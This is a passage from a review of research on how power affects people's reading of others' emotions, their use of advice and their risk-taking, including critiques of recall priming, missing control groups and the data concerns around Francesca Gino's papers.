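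A further difficulty with face-to-face studies is that the powerful person may have less information. Useem notes that people tend to mimic their superiors' expressions and body language, and so give them few reliable cues. Suppose a manager smiles as he announces a new rota, and his staff smile back. He may conclude that they like it, and an equally perceptive person in his place probably would too. Tests that use photographs or recordings avoid this problem because everyone sees or hears the same thing, but they also leave out much of what makes it hard for a boss to know what people think.

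The most recent large study found an effect in the opposite direction from the meta-analysis. Victoria Lee and colleagues gave emotion tests to 1,197 American adults, as Hedrih (2025) describes in *Individuals perceiving their social status as higher...*. People who placed themselves higher in society were worse at recognising the emotions of individuals. They were no worse at judging the emotions of groups or at a task that didn't involve people, so they probably weren't just careless. There was also preliminary evidence that people who thought their status had risen during their lives did worse.

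In that last study, participants looked back over their own lives and judged how far they had risen. The researchers didn't test anyone before and after, so the result doesn't establish that rising in the world changes people. The study was also about status rather than power, and it concerned how people rate their own standing. Someone with a high opinion of her standing may pay less attention to others whatever her actual position, which could partly explain why this result differs from the meta-analysis's finding about social class.

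### Responsibility and opportunity

Schmid Mast and colleagues think that the amount of power matters less than how people understand it. Drawing on research on corruption, they distinguish between seeing power as a responsibility towards others and seeing it as an opportunity to get more for oneself. They suggest that people who see it as a responsibility read others more accurately.

Schmid Mast and colleagues draw part of their evidence from the same meta-analysis. People whose dominance was empathic and responsible were better at reading others, while those whose dominance was egoistic and aggressive tended to be worse, though not to a statistically significant degree. This is suggestive, but it's a finding about personality. Empathic people can be expected to read others well, and they might do so just as well without power. Schmid Mast and colleagues also cite an experiment in support.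 A convincing test would randomly assign people to have more or less power, separately assign them to treat the position as a duty or as a perk, and then measure how well they read the people under them.

Other results in the review suggest that what powerful people notice depends on what they want or fear. People who hold power illegitimately are faster than legitimate powerholders at identifying anger in others, perhaps because anger could signal a threat to their position. When nothing threatens them, powerful people tend to assume that others resemble them. In one study, people inclined to dishonesty saw more of it in others when primed to feel high in power than when primed to feel low in power. Power might therefore lead a dishonest executive to suspect an honest deputy, or an honest executive to trust a dishonest one, even if neither executive has become less observant.

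This could also explain how someone might remember a lot about other people and still misread them. Schmid Mast and colleagues suggest that powerful people may store information about others because it might be useful later. Imagine two ward managers who have the same power and each run a team of nurses. One thinks her job is to look after her nurses, and the other thinks of the job as a step towards a better one. Both may know who can cover a night shift and who has trained in intensive care. If the responsibility account is right, the first is more likely to notice that a nurse has been close to tears all week.

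## Experiments on confidence and taking advice

A manager who misses the signs that her staff are unhappy can still find out if she listens when they tell her. Psychologists have tested whether power makes people less willing to listen, mostly by asking questions that have a correct answer. They can then measure how far people move their answers towards the advice they receive, and whether moving further would have made those answers more accurate.

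### How to measure the use of advice

In a typical experiment, a participant estimates something, such as a university's tuition fees. She then sees another person's estimate and can revise her own. As a formula, the weight on advice is:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose she first says 100, her adviser says 160, and she settles on 115. She has moved 15 of the 60 points between the two estimates, so the weight she gave the advice is 15/60 = 0.25. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored the advice and 1 if she had adopted it. If the truth is 130, her final answer is still 15 too low. Averaging the two estimates, which is a weight of 0.5, would have given 130.

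Averaging rarely works that well, but it is a good habit. Two people often err in opposite directions, and their errors then partly cancel. When both err in the same direction, the average is still closer than the worse estimate, and people usually can't tell beforehand whose estimate is worse. Yet most people, powerful or not, give advice much less than half the weight. To show that power makes people neglect advice, researchers therefore have to find that powerful people give it even less weight than others do.

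### Power, confidence and accuracy

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) reports four studies that tested the prediction that powerful people are more confident in their own judgment and therefore take less advice.

See and colleagues began with a survey of 208 people who were about to start a graduate business degree. Most were still working full-time, and on average they were 28 years old and had seven people reporting to them. They rated their own confidence and their power at work, such as their say over hiring and pay. About four co-workers per participant then rated how open that person was to other people's input. The correlation between power and taking advice was −0.09, too weak to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size. It became statistically significant only after adjusting for gender, for how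 long the co-workers had worked with the person, and for how good a leader they thought the person was (a standardised coefficient of −0.12, p = 0.03). The last adjustment can be defended, since people who like a colleague may rate that colleague highly on everything, but a result that appears only after adjustments is less convincing. See and colleagues also left out ratings from direct reports, using only those from peers and team members. The survey is therefore weak evidence about whether bosses listen to the people under them.

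In the second study, See and colleagues measured behavior by having 63 undergraduates estimate the fees at seven universities, then showing them estimates that supposedly came from another student. These estimates were the correct answers, rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. Students who generally felt more powerful gave the advice less weight, with a correlation of −0.33. But the researchers only measured the students' sense of power, so some other trait could explain why they gave the advice less weight.

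In the third study, an online experiment, 254 adults looked at photographs of three jars of coins and estimated how much money each held. See and colleagues then randomly assigned them to write about a time when they had power, a time when they lacked it, or their recent meals. The participants then saw advice, which was again correct. The high-power group gave it an average weight of 0.19, the low-power group 0.28 and the control group 0.26. The gap between high and low power was roughly 0.4 standard deviations. The control group behaved much like the low-power group, so feeling powerful seems to have made people less open to advice, rather than feeling powerless making them more open.

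In the fourth study, 126 undergraduates estimated university fees and received real estimates from earlier participants as advice, so the advice could be wrong. The high-power group gave it a weight of 0.19 and the low-power group 0.25. The two groups were about equally accurate before seeing the advice, but afterwards the high-power group's answers were off by an average of $10,015 and the low-power group's by $8,748.

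The claim that power makes people's final judgments worse rests on this gap, which is weak evidence. The p-value was 0.086, so a gap at least this large would appear about one time in twelve even if power made no difference. See and colleagues found stronger evidence by comparing each group's accuracy with what it would have achieved by always averaging. The high-power group did $1,542 worse than that, and the low-power group did $498 worse (p = 0.013).

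They also asked participants how many of their seven answers were within $2,000 of the truth. The high-power group guessed 2.84 too many and the low-power group 2.14 too many. Moore and Healy call this overestimation. Both groups had the same task, so its difficulty can't explain the difference.

The effect of power was small compared with the general neglect of advice. In the example where the truth is 130, giving advice a weight of 0.25 produces an answer of 115, and a weight of 0.19 produces about 111. Power therefore raises the error from 15 to about 19, but averaging one's own estimate with the advice would have eliminated the error in either case. If these numbers hold outside the laboratory, an organisation would gain more by teaching everyone to average than by undoing the effect of power on its leaders.

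### Is confidence the reason?

In all four studies, people with more power were more confident. See and colleagues tested whether this explained why powerful people took less advice by checking how much the link between power and advice shrank after controlling for confidence. In the fourth study the coefficient went from −0.21 to −0.11, so confidence could account for about half the effect. In the third, which was larger, it went only from −0.16 to −0.14. See and colleagues also estimated the indirect effect, which is the effect of power on confidence multiplied by the association between confidence and taking advice. Its 95% interval excluded zero every time.

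Confidence therefore seems to be part of the explanation, possibly a small part. See and colleagues randomly assigned people to feel powerful but not to feel confident, so something that accompanies confidence could be responsible instead. They tested two alternatives and found that mood didn't explain the effect in the second study, and people's ratings of their own perspective taking didn't explain it in the third. The findings on advice therefore don't seem to depend on the claim that power weakens perspective taking, and some of the best-known evidence for that claim has failed to replicate.

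In *Power and Overconfident Decision-Making* (2012), Fast, Sivanathan and colleagues studied decisions more directly. Their five experiments used essays about power, a measure of people's power at work, and roles with more or less power. Participants with more power made overconfident decisions that lost them money, but not when the researchers made them feel incompetent in the area where they had power. Fast and colleagues concluded that power makes people overconfident only when it makes them feel powerful. If so, a chief executive who feels incompetent at her job may be no more overconfident than her staff.

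### Ignoring experts

The claim that powerful people ignore even experts comes from *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012). The results need more caution than their size suggests, because Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation into data in other papers. She denies wrongdoing.

Tost and colleagues start from the idea that a boss depends slightly on an expert because she has something he needs. He may see this as a challenge to his position and start competing with her over who is right. Competing makes him surer of himself, so he dismisses her advice. A novice doesn't threaten his position, and he ignores her advice only because he thinks it is worth little.

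In their first experiment, 107 students guessed people's weight from photographs, earning a dollar for each guess within ten pounds. Those who had written about having power completely ignored the advice on 66% of their judgments, compared with 34% in the control group and 26% among those who had written about lacking power. The second experiment, with 132 students, again used jars of coins. Tost and colleagues told some students that their adviser had practised for ten rounds with feedback. Low-power students gave this adviser's advice more weight than an unpractised adviser's, but high-power students didn't. The difference between these two patterns narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

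The third experiment, with 199 students, gave the clearest result. Tost and colleagues told students that their adviser had been either a top 5% performer (the "expert") or an average performer in an earlier session. High-power students ignored the expert on 56% of their judgments and the average performer on 53%. Low-power students ignored the expert on only 7% and the average performer on 31%. When the adviser was an expert, high-power students also reported feeling more competitive than low-power students did (5.70 versus 4.32 on a seven-point scale). But they answered this question after giving their final estimates, so rejecting the expert's advice might itself have made them feel competitive.

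In the last experiment, all 202 adults wrote about having power. Some expected to cooperate with their adviser on a later task and others expected to compete. The cooperative group ignored experts on 15% of judgments and the competitive group on 39%. This suggests that putting leaders and their advisers on the same side could help leaders take advice. But because there was no low-power group, we can't tell whether this helps powerful people more than others.

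### Whether the paper on experts still stands

In 2023 the blog Data Colada presented evidence of fraud in four papers Gino had co-written, and journals retracted all four. For one of them, Harvard's investigators had an original data file from Gino's account with the survey company Qualtrics. In *Harvard's Gino Report Reveals How A Dataset Was Altered*, Simmons (2024) compared that file with the published one and showed how someone had changed the data to produce the result. The blog's three writers, signing as "Joe Leif Uri", described evidence of fraud in a fifth paper in *Data Falsificada #5* (2026), and they believe that many more contain fabricated data.

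Gino sued Harvard, and in November 2026 a federal judge dismissed all eight of her claims (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino's Claims, Averting Trial*). She has since asked the judge to reconsider one of them, for breach of contract (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*).

The paper on advice is not one of those five, and the accepted manuscript in Harvard's online repository carries no retraction notice. But Gino helped collect the data for all four of its experiments, according to Many Co-Authors, a site that collects her co-authors' accounts of where the data in their joint papers came from. Both of her co-authors on this paper responded, though the people who run the site warn that they haven't checked anyone's answers. Tost and colleagues write in the manuscript that they ran the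 studies at research centres at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina, but this doesn't establish who handled the data files afterwards. To settle the matter, somebody would have to compare the original records with the published numbers, as investigators did for the retracted paper.

The size of the effects is another reason for caution. See and colleagues and Tost and colleagues both had people estimate the value of coins in jars and write the same sort of essay. The gap in weight on advice between high-power and low-power participants was 0.09 for See and colleagues and 0.49 for Tost and colleagues, or roughly 0.4 and 1.4 standard deviations. This difference isn't evidence of fraud, since one team tested adults online, the other tested students in person and paid them for accuracy, and the participants received different advice. Still, 1.4 standard deviations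 is a very large effect for writing a few sentences about a memory, especially when a similar essay had almost no effect in the large replication of the email experiment.

I would treat the finding about experts as unconfirmed until another team replicates it. The broader claim that power makes people take less advice doesn't depend on Gino's data, because she didn't work on See's paper.

### Power as a responsibility

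Schmid Mast and colleagues suggested that people who see power as a responsibility read others better than those who see it as an opportunity. In *Whether Power Holders Construe Their Power as Responsibility or Opportunity*, De Wit, Scheepers and colleagues (2017) tested whether people who see power as a responsibility also take more advice.

De Wit and colleagues first surveyed 49 supervisors in Australia, Malaysia and Israel, and asked their subordinates how well the supervisors took advice. This fills a gap left by See and colleagues' survey, which used only ratings from peers and team members. De Wit and colleagues found no overall relation between how powerful supervisors felt and how well they took advice. Among supervisors who saw their power mainly as an opportunity, those who felt more powerful took less advice, but among those who saw it mainly as a responsibility, feeling powerful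 made no difference. With only 49 supervisors and about nine control variables, either result could easily be a fluke, and the survey could have missed a modest overall effect.

De Wit and colleagues then ran an experiment with people who held powerful jobs in Chile and the Netherlands, and included 199 of them in the analysis. Participants estimated the cost of a luxury holiday, a set of office furniture and an American business degree. Some then wrote about a time at work when their power had felt like a responsibility, others wrote about a time when it had given them opportunities, and a control group wrote about their last working day. All the participants then saw the correct answers, presented as advice from experts such as a travel company employee. The responsibility group gave this advice 0.43 standard deviations more weight than the opportunity group did. The control group fell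 between them and didn't differ significantly from either.

In a second experiment, participants held power over somebody in the next room, so the experiment didn't rely on a memory. De Wit and colleagues made each of 75 students the captain of a two-person team. The captain decided the team's answers and how to divide any bonus. The teammate, who secretly worked for the researchers, gave advice and her reasons by webcam. The researchers told some captains that they had the opportunity to decide and others that they were responsible for deciding. Captains who were told they were responsible gave the advice more weight than those told they had the opportunity, by 0.66 standard deviations, and more weight than captains whose instructions mentioned neither, by 1.00 standard deviation.

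The way people understood their power didn't affect their confidence in either experiment. It also didn't affect how competitive or powerful the captains felt, but it did affect how valuable they thought the advice was. De Wit and colleagues suggest that someone who feels obliged to decide welcomes help, while someone who enjoys being free to decide may see advice as a restriction. But the captains rated the advice after using or rejecting it, so they may have adjusted their ratings to justify their choice.

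This is consistent with See and colleagues' findings. Confidence may partly explain why powerful people take less advice than powerless people, while the value powerful people place on advice partly explains why some of them take more than others. Everyone in De Wit and colleagues' experiments had power, so the experiments couldn't replicate the finding that power makes people take less advice. But they suggest that a company might get its managers to listen without first making them doubt themselves.

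De Wit and colleagues also think that people see power as an opportunity by default, because the control groups behaved like the opportunity groups. The evidence for this is weak, because in the larger experiment the control group wasn't reliably different from the responsibility group either.

### When it is reasonable to discount advice

The experiments that used essays to make people feel powerful assigned the essays at random, so the high-power participants knew no more than anyone else and had no good reason to trust themselves more. Outside the laboratory, a senior person may have risen because she knows more, or she may see reports that her staff don't. See and colleagues accept that people should rely more on their own judgment when they are substantially more accurate than others.

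A standard result in statistics gives an idea of how much more accurate they would have to be. Suppose that two people's errors are independent and that neither person tends to guess too high or too low. Then:

best weight on advice = A² / (A² + B²)

A is the typical size of the person's own errors and B is the typical size of the adviser's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the adviser's errors are typically twice as large, the best weight is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. See and colleagues' high-power participants gave advice a weight of 0.19, which would have been about right if their advisers' errors had typically been twice as large as their own. In the fourth study, though, the advisers were students at the same university. A surgeon may be right to give a hospital accountant's opinion about an anaesthetic a weight of 0.2 or less, and the accountant may be right to discount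 the surgeon's opinion of the budget just as heavily.

People who have already consulted others should also give less weight to each new opinion. Tost and colleagues point out that the first piece of advice is worth far more than the second or third. Suppose a minister's estimate is already the average of her own judgment and those of three officials, and all four judgments are equally good. A fourth official's equally good opinion then deserves a weight of one fifth. A researcher who saw only this last conversation would think the minister as stubborn as See and colleagues' high-power participants, even though she had given everyone's advice the right weight.

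The formula assumes that advisers say what they think, but people who advise chief executives often flatter them. It also assumes that leaders know how accurate they are. The captains in De Wit and colleagues' experiment had some apparent evidence of their accuracy, because the researchers had told them that they beat their teammate at estimating the number of marbles in two vases. This was a reason to trust themselves a little more, though doing well with marbles is weak evidence that someone knows the price of a holiday.

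A person who discounts advice because she knows more should still listen more to experts than to novices, and more on subjects outside her own field. The disputed finding about experts would therefore matter if true. Superior knowledge could explain why a powerful person ignores novices, but not why she gives advice from one of the best performers no more weight than advice from an average one.

Some leaders may also reject good advice to protect their position, because relying on others can look like incompetence, as Tost and colleagues note. In See and colleagues' survey, however, co-workers rated people who took advice as better leaders, with a correlation of 0.57. The same co-workers rated both advice-taking and leadership, so part of the correlation may reflect how much they liked each colleague.

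A company could find out whether one of its executives discounts advice too much by recording her first estimates, the advice she received and her final estimates over a year or so, and then checking them against the outcomes. It could then calculate, as See and colleagues did with the university fees, how much more accurate she would have been if she had averaged her first estimates with the advice.

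## Experiments on risk and the sense of control

A manager who gives little weight to advice may go ahead with plans that a colleague would have talked her out of. She may also prefer riskier plans, as approach-inhibition theory predicts. Other psychologists expected power to make people more cautious, since powerful people have a lot to protect and powerless people have little to lose.

### Optimism about danger

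*Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (2006), by Cameron Anderson and Adam Galinsky, is the best-known evidence that power leads to risk-taking. It reports five studies of students, which a press release on Newswise describes one by one.

The first two studies measured only what people expected to happen. In Study 1, students who generally felt more powerful were more optimistic about their futures, including their chances of enjoying their first job and avoiding gum disease. They also thought they were less likely to hit turbulence on a flight, which no passenger can influence. In Study 2, students primed to feel powerful gave more optimistic estimates of dangers such as floods, fires and heart disease than students primed to feel powerless.

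In Studies 3 and 4, Anderson and Galinsky tested risk-taking with hypothetical choices. In Study 3, they primed participants with the idea of power without their noticing, then asked them how a large car manufacturer should handle plant closures and layoffs. The high-power group was more likely to pick the riskier plan. In Study 4, students said how likely they would be to have sex without a condom in an imagined situation. Those who felt powerful saw less danger in it and were more willing to do it.

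Only Study 5 recorded what participants actually did. Students played job candidates and recruiters in a negotiation, and those who felt more powerful revealed more about what they wanted. But Anderson and Galinsky didn't assign the feeling of power in this study, so the link may exist only because outgoing students both felt more powerful and talked more. Anderson points out that revealing information can help both sides reach a better deal, though a negotiator who reveals everything can also "get taken to the cleaners".

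Anderson and Galinsky concluded that power made people take risks by making the risks look smaller, and that people's belief in their own abilities didn't explain the effect. The press release extends the findings to chief executives and heads of state, with Bill Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky as an example, but five studies of students are weak evidence about such leaders.

### Rolling the dice

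Nathanael Fast, Deborah Gruenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2009 that power gives people an illusion of control. In their first experiment, 38 people wrote about having power, lacking it, or something unrelated. The researchers then offered them money for correctly predicting the roll of a die and let them choose whether to roll it themselves or have the experimenter do it. Everyone in the high-power group chose to roll, compared with 69% of the control group and 58% of the low-power group.

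It makes no difference who rolls a fair die, so Fast and colleagues took powerful people's preference for rolling it themselves as a sign that they felt they could influence the result. But rolling it has no downside, so a person might prefer to do it without believing that it helps. Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) had already found in *From power to action* that power makes people readier to act. Participants with power in a group task were more likely to take another card in a simulated game of blackjack, and people primed with power were more likely to do something about an annoying electric fan. A preference for acting could explain why powerful people take the card and roll the die, whatever they believe about the odds.

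The later experiments by Fast and colleagues are better evidence for the illusion because the researchers asked people how much control they had. Power increased people's belief that they could control things they had no control over, and this belief statistically explained part of the link between power and optimism.

### Losses that hurt less

Most people dislike losing £100 more than they enjoy gaining £100, which psychologists call loss aversion. Inesi (2010), in *Power and loss aversion*, predicted that power would reduce it both by making gains look better and by making losses look less bad. Across four experiments, the last of which used a choice with real consequences, power made people expect losses to hurt less but didn't make gains look any better. This only partly fits approach-inhibition theory, according to which power makes people notice rewards more as well as threats less.

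### Taking more risks without liking risk more

Each of these changes could make a person gamble more even if her taste for risk, meaning how much she likes or dislikes uncertainty itself, stayed the same. Suppose a bet pays G if it succeeds and costs L if it fails, and a person thinks it will succeed with probability p. A simple model of how she values it is:

value of the bet = p × G − (1 − p) × λ × L

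Here λ is how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. She takes the bet if the value is above zero.

Take a manager considering a project that would make £150,000 or lose £100,000, with even odds. If losses hurt her twice as much as gains please her, the value is 75,000 − 100,000 = −25,000, and she turns it down. Now suppose that power makes her more optimistic, so that she puts the chance of success at 0.6. The value becomes 90,000 − 80,000 = 10,000, and she goes ahead. An illusion of control would have the same effect on p, but only for projects that she runs herself. She would still turn down the identical project if a colleague were running it. If instead power makes losses hurt less, as Inesi found, p stays at 0.5 but λ might fall to 1.4. The value is then 75,000 − 70,000 = 5,000, and she goes ahead again. (Economists often count loss aversion as part of a person's attitude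 to risk, so whether this last case leaves her taste for risk unchanged is partly a matter of definition.)

Her firm could correct her optimism by showing her how often similar projects have succeeded, but this wouldn't affect λ. The firm might not want to change λ, because at even odds the project makes £25,000 on average, so the manager who hated losses was turning down good business. Taking more risks is a failure of judgment only if the risks are bad, and experiments that count risky choices often don't show whether the risks were bad.

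### Insecure and illegitimate power

Jon Maner and colleagues found in 2007 that power can also make people more cautious, when they strongly desire power and their position is at stake. Ronay and von Hippel (2010), in *Power, testosterone, and risk‐taking*, treat this as a limit on Anderson and Galinsky's result. It makes sense that someone who badly wants to stay in charge would avoid gambles that could lose her the job. People who want power are more likely to seek it, so this caution may be more common among power-holders outside the laboratory, such as in boardrooms, than among students whom an experimenter has picked at random.

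*Risk-Taking by Those Who Have Something to Lose and Nothing to Gain* (Jordan, Sivanathan and Galinsky, 2011) reports four studies in which people took the most risks if they had power they might lose, or had no power and no prospect of getting any. People with secure power, and powerless people who might rise, were more careful. The pattern appeared in a business scenario, a game of blackjack and a balloon-pumping task. Jordan and colleagues think the cause is stress. Their article for Social Science Space compares the pattern to the anthropologist Robert Sapolsky's research on primates, in which high-ranking males behave less riskily than low-ranking ones only under certain conditions in the hierarchy.

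These results are hard to reconcile with Maner's, though the two teams may have been studying different people. Maner found caution in those who cared most about power, while Jordan and colleagues report averages over everyone. The need to save a position can't explain why people with insecure power took more risks in a balloon task, though it would be a sensible reason for a leader to gamble when nothing else could keep her in power.

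Jordan's results also conflict with Anderson and Galinsky's. Among people whose positions were secure, the powerless took more risks than the powerful. Galinsky worked on both papers, so this isn't a dispute between rival research groups. The conflict suggests that the original finding depends on conditions that the 2006 experiments did not measure.

One such condition may be whether people think the power is deserved. In four experiments published in 2008, Joris Lammers, Galinsky and colleagues used essays, word tasks and assigned roles to make power seem either legitimate or illegitimate. When it seemed legitimate, powerful people were more inclined than powerless people to go after what they wanted. When it seemed illegitimate, powerless people were at least as inclined to do so, and sometimes more. This held for willingness to negotiate in one experiment and for preference for risk in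 two others. A subordinate who thinks his boss got the job by cheating may feel he has little reason to follow the rules, while the boss may worry about being found out.

Anderson and Galinsky also found that power had a weaker effect on risk-taking when the powerful person felt responsible. De Wit and colleagues later found something similar about advice.

### Later tests with real rewards

Galinsky co-wrote most of the papers above, so tests by researchers outside his group are especially useful. The most favourable come from Poland, where Sekścińska and Rudzinska-Wojciechowska (2021) studied the investment decisions of 645 people in *How Power Influences Decision-Makers’ Investment Behavior*. Those in a state of power took more risk than a control group, and those who lacked power took less, whether they had just made or lost money. The powerful group reacted more strongly to gains and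 the powerless group to losses. The reaction to gains fits approach-inhibition theory better than Inesi's results do.

Sekścińska, Rudzinska-Wojciechowska and Jaworska (2022), in *The effect of state and trait power on financial risk-taking*, followed this with three preregistered studies of working adults, publishing their plans in advance. Participants divided money between a bank account and stocks, and made ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery. Their choices affected how many reward points they earned.

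In the first study, of 328 people, those with a greater sense of power put more into stocks, but the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.18 for the two investment decisions. The correlation for the lotteries was 0.15.

In the second study, Sekścińska and colleagues assigned power at random. Some participants judged another person's writing and decided whether to reward it. Others expected someone to judge theirs, and a control group did the writing task with nobody judging it. These were the results for the 371 people in the analysis:

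| | Power | Control | Lack of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share put into stocks, first decision | 59% | 50% | 40% |
| Riskier lotteries chosen, out of ten | 6.4 | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Optimism, on a five-point scale | 3.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |

The power group took more risk than the control group, by about 0.3 standard deviations for stocks and nearly 0.6 for lotteries. In the usual version of the lottery task, a person who cared only about the average payoff would choose the riskier lottery six times. If Sekścińska and colleagues kept the usual payoffs, the power group came closest to maximising their expected winnings.

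The groups didn't differ in how risky they thought the choices were. This doesn't fit Anderson and Galinsky's explanation, in which powerful people gamble because they see less danger. The lottery task also stated the odds, so participants had no reason to disagree about them. The powerful group may have expected to be lucky, been less bothered by losing, or liked risk more. However, participants rated the risks after choosing, which may have affected their ratings.

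The third study, of 267 people, assigned optimism as well as power, by asking participants to interpret ambiguous events optimistically or pessimistically. Both made people invest more in stocks, power by 19 percentage points and optimism by 14. This is better evidence that optimism causes risk-taking than a correlation would be. The other main result, about the link between a person's usual sense of power and risk-taking, is less clear. According to the summary, the link was strongest when people had both power and optimism, but in the detailed figures for stocks, it was strongest among people who were optimistic but lacked power. The link did disappear when people were both powerless and pessimistic.

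*The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger experiment, which found almost no effect of power on risk-taking. The researchers gave more than 1,600 people online either the usual essay task about power or a small amount of real power. Those with real power divided five lottery tickets among five other people, while their control group only watched. Everyone then did three tests of risk-taking. When asked how willing they were to take risks, people with power rated themselves 0.17 points higher on a seven-point scale, or about 0.1 standard deviations. Nothing was at stake in this answer, so some may have given it because they thought the researchers wanted it.

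The other two tests paid people according to their choices. In one, each pump of a balloon earned a point but raised the chance that it would burst and wipe out that round's points. People averaged about 19 pumps, and power added about a quarter of a pump. In the other, people chose between an even chance of $7 and various guaranteed sums. Power changed the sum at which they stopped gambling by about a cent. The standard errors imply 95% intervals that exclude an increase of more than about 0.12 standard deviations on either test. Khademi and colleagues also compared people who wrote about having power with people who wrote about lacking it, which should have made a difference easier to find.

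It isn't obvious why the Polish results are so much larger, since both teams gave some participants real control over other people's rewards. Judging someone's writing might make a person feel competent as well as powerful, while handing out lottery tickets requires no skill. Fast and colleagues' work on overconfident decisions suggests that feeling competent could matter. The Polish participants were also choosing between a guaranteed four reward points and a gamble that paid between one and seven, so they had little to lose by acting as they thought powerful people should. An experiment that gave people both kinds of power and then the same paid tests could settle this.

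Khishignyam, Bumdari and Badamdash (2022), in *Power, Optimism and Risk-taking in the case of Mongolia*, adapted Anderson and Galinsky's methods and found no effect of power on students' choices in a scenario about saving jobs at a construction company. They also gave the scenario to 47 people who supervised others in real life, including chief executives and a few members of parliament. Of these supervisors, 70% chose the safe plan when the plans were described in terms of jobs saved, and 58% chose the gamble when they were described in terms of jobs lost. But no subordinates did the same task for comparison, and the paper contradicts itself on whether power is associated with optimism. The study is therefore weak evidence against an effect, though it is one of the few to test the idea on people with real authority.

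### Who should gamble and who should play safe

If the positive findings are right, power-holders are most likely to gamble when they think they deserve their position, feel no great responsibility to the people affected, and are considering a venture with unknown odds that they will run themselves. A founder taking her own company into a new country might be an example. A director whose appointment looks rigged would be no more inclined to gamble than his staff, and a head teacher who feels a duty to her pupils would take fewer risks than the founder.

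The predictions conflict for a leader who may soon lose her job. Maner's findings imply that she will avoid risks if she cares a lot about keeping power, while Jordan's imply that stress will push her towards gambling, even on matters unrelated to her job. The predictions also conflict for secure leaders. Anderson and Galinsky would expect them to take more risks than their subordinates, while Jordan and colleagues would expect them to take fewer risks than subordinates who are stuck where they are. If Khademi and colleagues' results hold more widely, power by itself should hardly change how much any of these people gamble with their own money.

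## How far the laboratory findings can be trusted

Many experiments on power use recall priming, which compares people who wrote about having power with people who wrote about lacking it. This method is quick and cheap, but its results are hard to interpret, and combining hundreds of such experiments doesn't solve the problem.

### The missing baseline

Suppose a researcher gives three groups a 20-question test of reading faces. People who have just written about having power average 14, as do people who have written about an ordinary day, while people who have written about lacking power average 17. Feeling powerful has not changed people's scores, but feeling powerless has made them more attentive, perhaps because they are watching for trouble. A researcher who left out the ordinary-day group would see the powerful score three points lower than the powerless, and could easily report that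 power makes people worse at reading faces. A company that believed this might send its directors on an empathy course to fix a problem that power had not caused.

Most studies of power have no control group. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018), in *Low power individuals in social power research*, reviewed 399 studies from 153 articles. Of these, 257 (64.4%) compared only high power with low power, 68 (17.0%) compared both with a control group, and 74 (18.6%) compared just one of them with a control group. Comparing only high power with low power can't show which group changed. Yet researchers who made that comparison attributed the difference to high power 52.5% of the time and to low power only 6.2%.

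Approach-inhibition theory encourages this mistake because it treats high and low power as opposite ends of one scale. Schaerer and colleagues point out that the approach and inhibition systems are separate structures in the nervous system. Evidence that power activates one is therefore little reason to think that powerlessness activates the other.

High and low power can even have the same effect. Schaerer and colleagues argue that any unequal relationship makes both people think more about what they can get out of each other. In their two experiments, low-power participants took less action than high-power ones, as most theories predict, but were just as inclined to treat other people as tools. Suppose the powerful and the powerless had both scored 14 on the test of faces and the control group 17. Without the control group, researchers would have seen no difference. If they had compared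 only the powerful with the control group, they would have found a real effect but wouldn't have known that subordinates show it too. Of the 74 studies that compared just one of the two power groups with a control group, 71 looked at high power.

See and colleagues' experiment with jars of coins and Sekścińska and colleagues' experiment on investments each had a control group, but the experiments on drawing an E and reading a sarcastic email did not. The claims about advice and risk are therefore better supported than the claim about seeing other viewpoints.

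Even a control group may not be neutral. Schaerer and colleagues cite research that tracked people over several days and found them more often in low-power positions than in high-power ones. A student in the control group who writes about yesterday may well describe lecturers and shift managers telling her what to do. That could be why See and colleagues' control group gave advice about as much weight as their low-power group did.

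### What recall priming changes

In 2012 the psychologists Pascal Burgmer and Birte Englich reported that priming German students to feel powerful made them better at putting golf balls and throwing darts. The golfers wrote about having power, and the dart players did a word search containing words about power. The effects were 0.71 and 0.73 standard deviations, which is large for such brief exercises. If the effects were real, the students in the control group must have been playing far below their ability.

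Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, repeated the golf experiment with 73 American students, who each took eight putts. The power group holed 4.25 on average and the control group 4.05. Both groups scored higher than the German students, so the task may have been too easy. A different experimenter therefore tested another 70 students from twice the distance. The power group holed 2.31 and the control group 1.71, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.11). In two online experiments, people traced shapes with a mouse that moved the cursor in mirror image, and power made almost no difference. Across all four experiments the effect was 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.22.

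One might suspect that the essays had failed to make anyone feel powerful. Raters who didn't know the purpose of the study could easily tell the two kinds of essay apart. But when Cusack and colleagues asked participants after the task how much they had felt in charge, the groups differed by only about 0.4 standard deviations. In earlier experiments, researchers who asked straight after the essay had found a difference of 2.5. The feeling may fade within minutes, or people's performance on the task may colour their answers. (Cusack and colleagues also used a shorter rating scale than the original by mistake, which may have squeezed the groups together.)

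A more basic problem with this check is that participants reported how much in charge they had felt during the event they remembered. A student can truthfully say that she felt very much in charge when she captained a hockey team, yet feel no different now. The check therefore confirms little more than that people chose the right sort of memory.

Performance also didn't closely track how powerful people felt. In the first online experiment, the power group reported having felt clearly more in charge but traced no better. In a later word-puzzle experiment, the power group found about three more words than the control group, though both groups reported feeling equally in charge. That difference wasn't statistically significant either, and if it is real, it may have little to do with power. Cusack and colleagues suggest that people may find it more engaging to write about a time when they had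 power than about yesterday.

Other kinds of priming have also replicated poorly. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of experiments in which researchers tried to influence people's behaviour by bringing an idea to mind. Of the 18 replications that included an original author, 12 succeeded. None of the other 52 did, and their average effect was 0.002 standard deviations. Writing an essay about a memory had almost no effect on the email task in *Many Labs 3*, even though it is less subtle than many of these methods and so might be expected to work where they fail.

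### Memories that are hard to find

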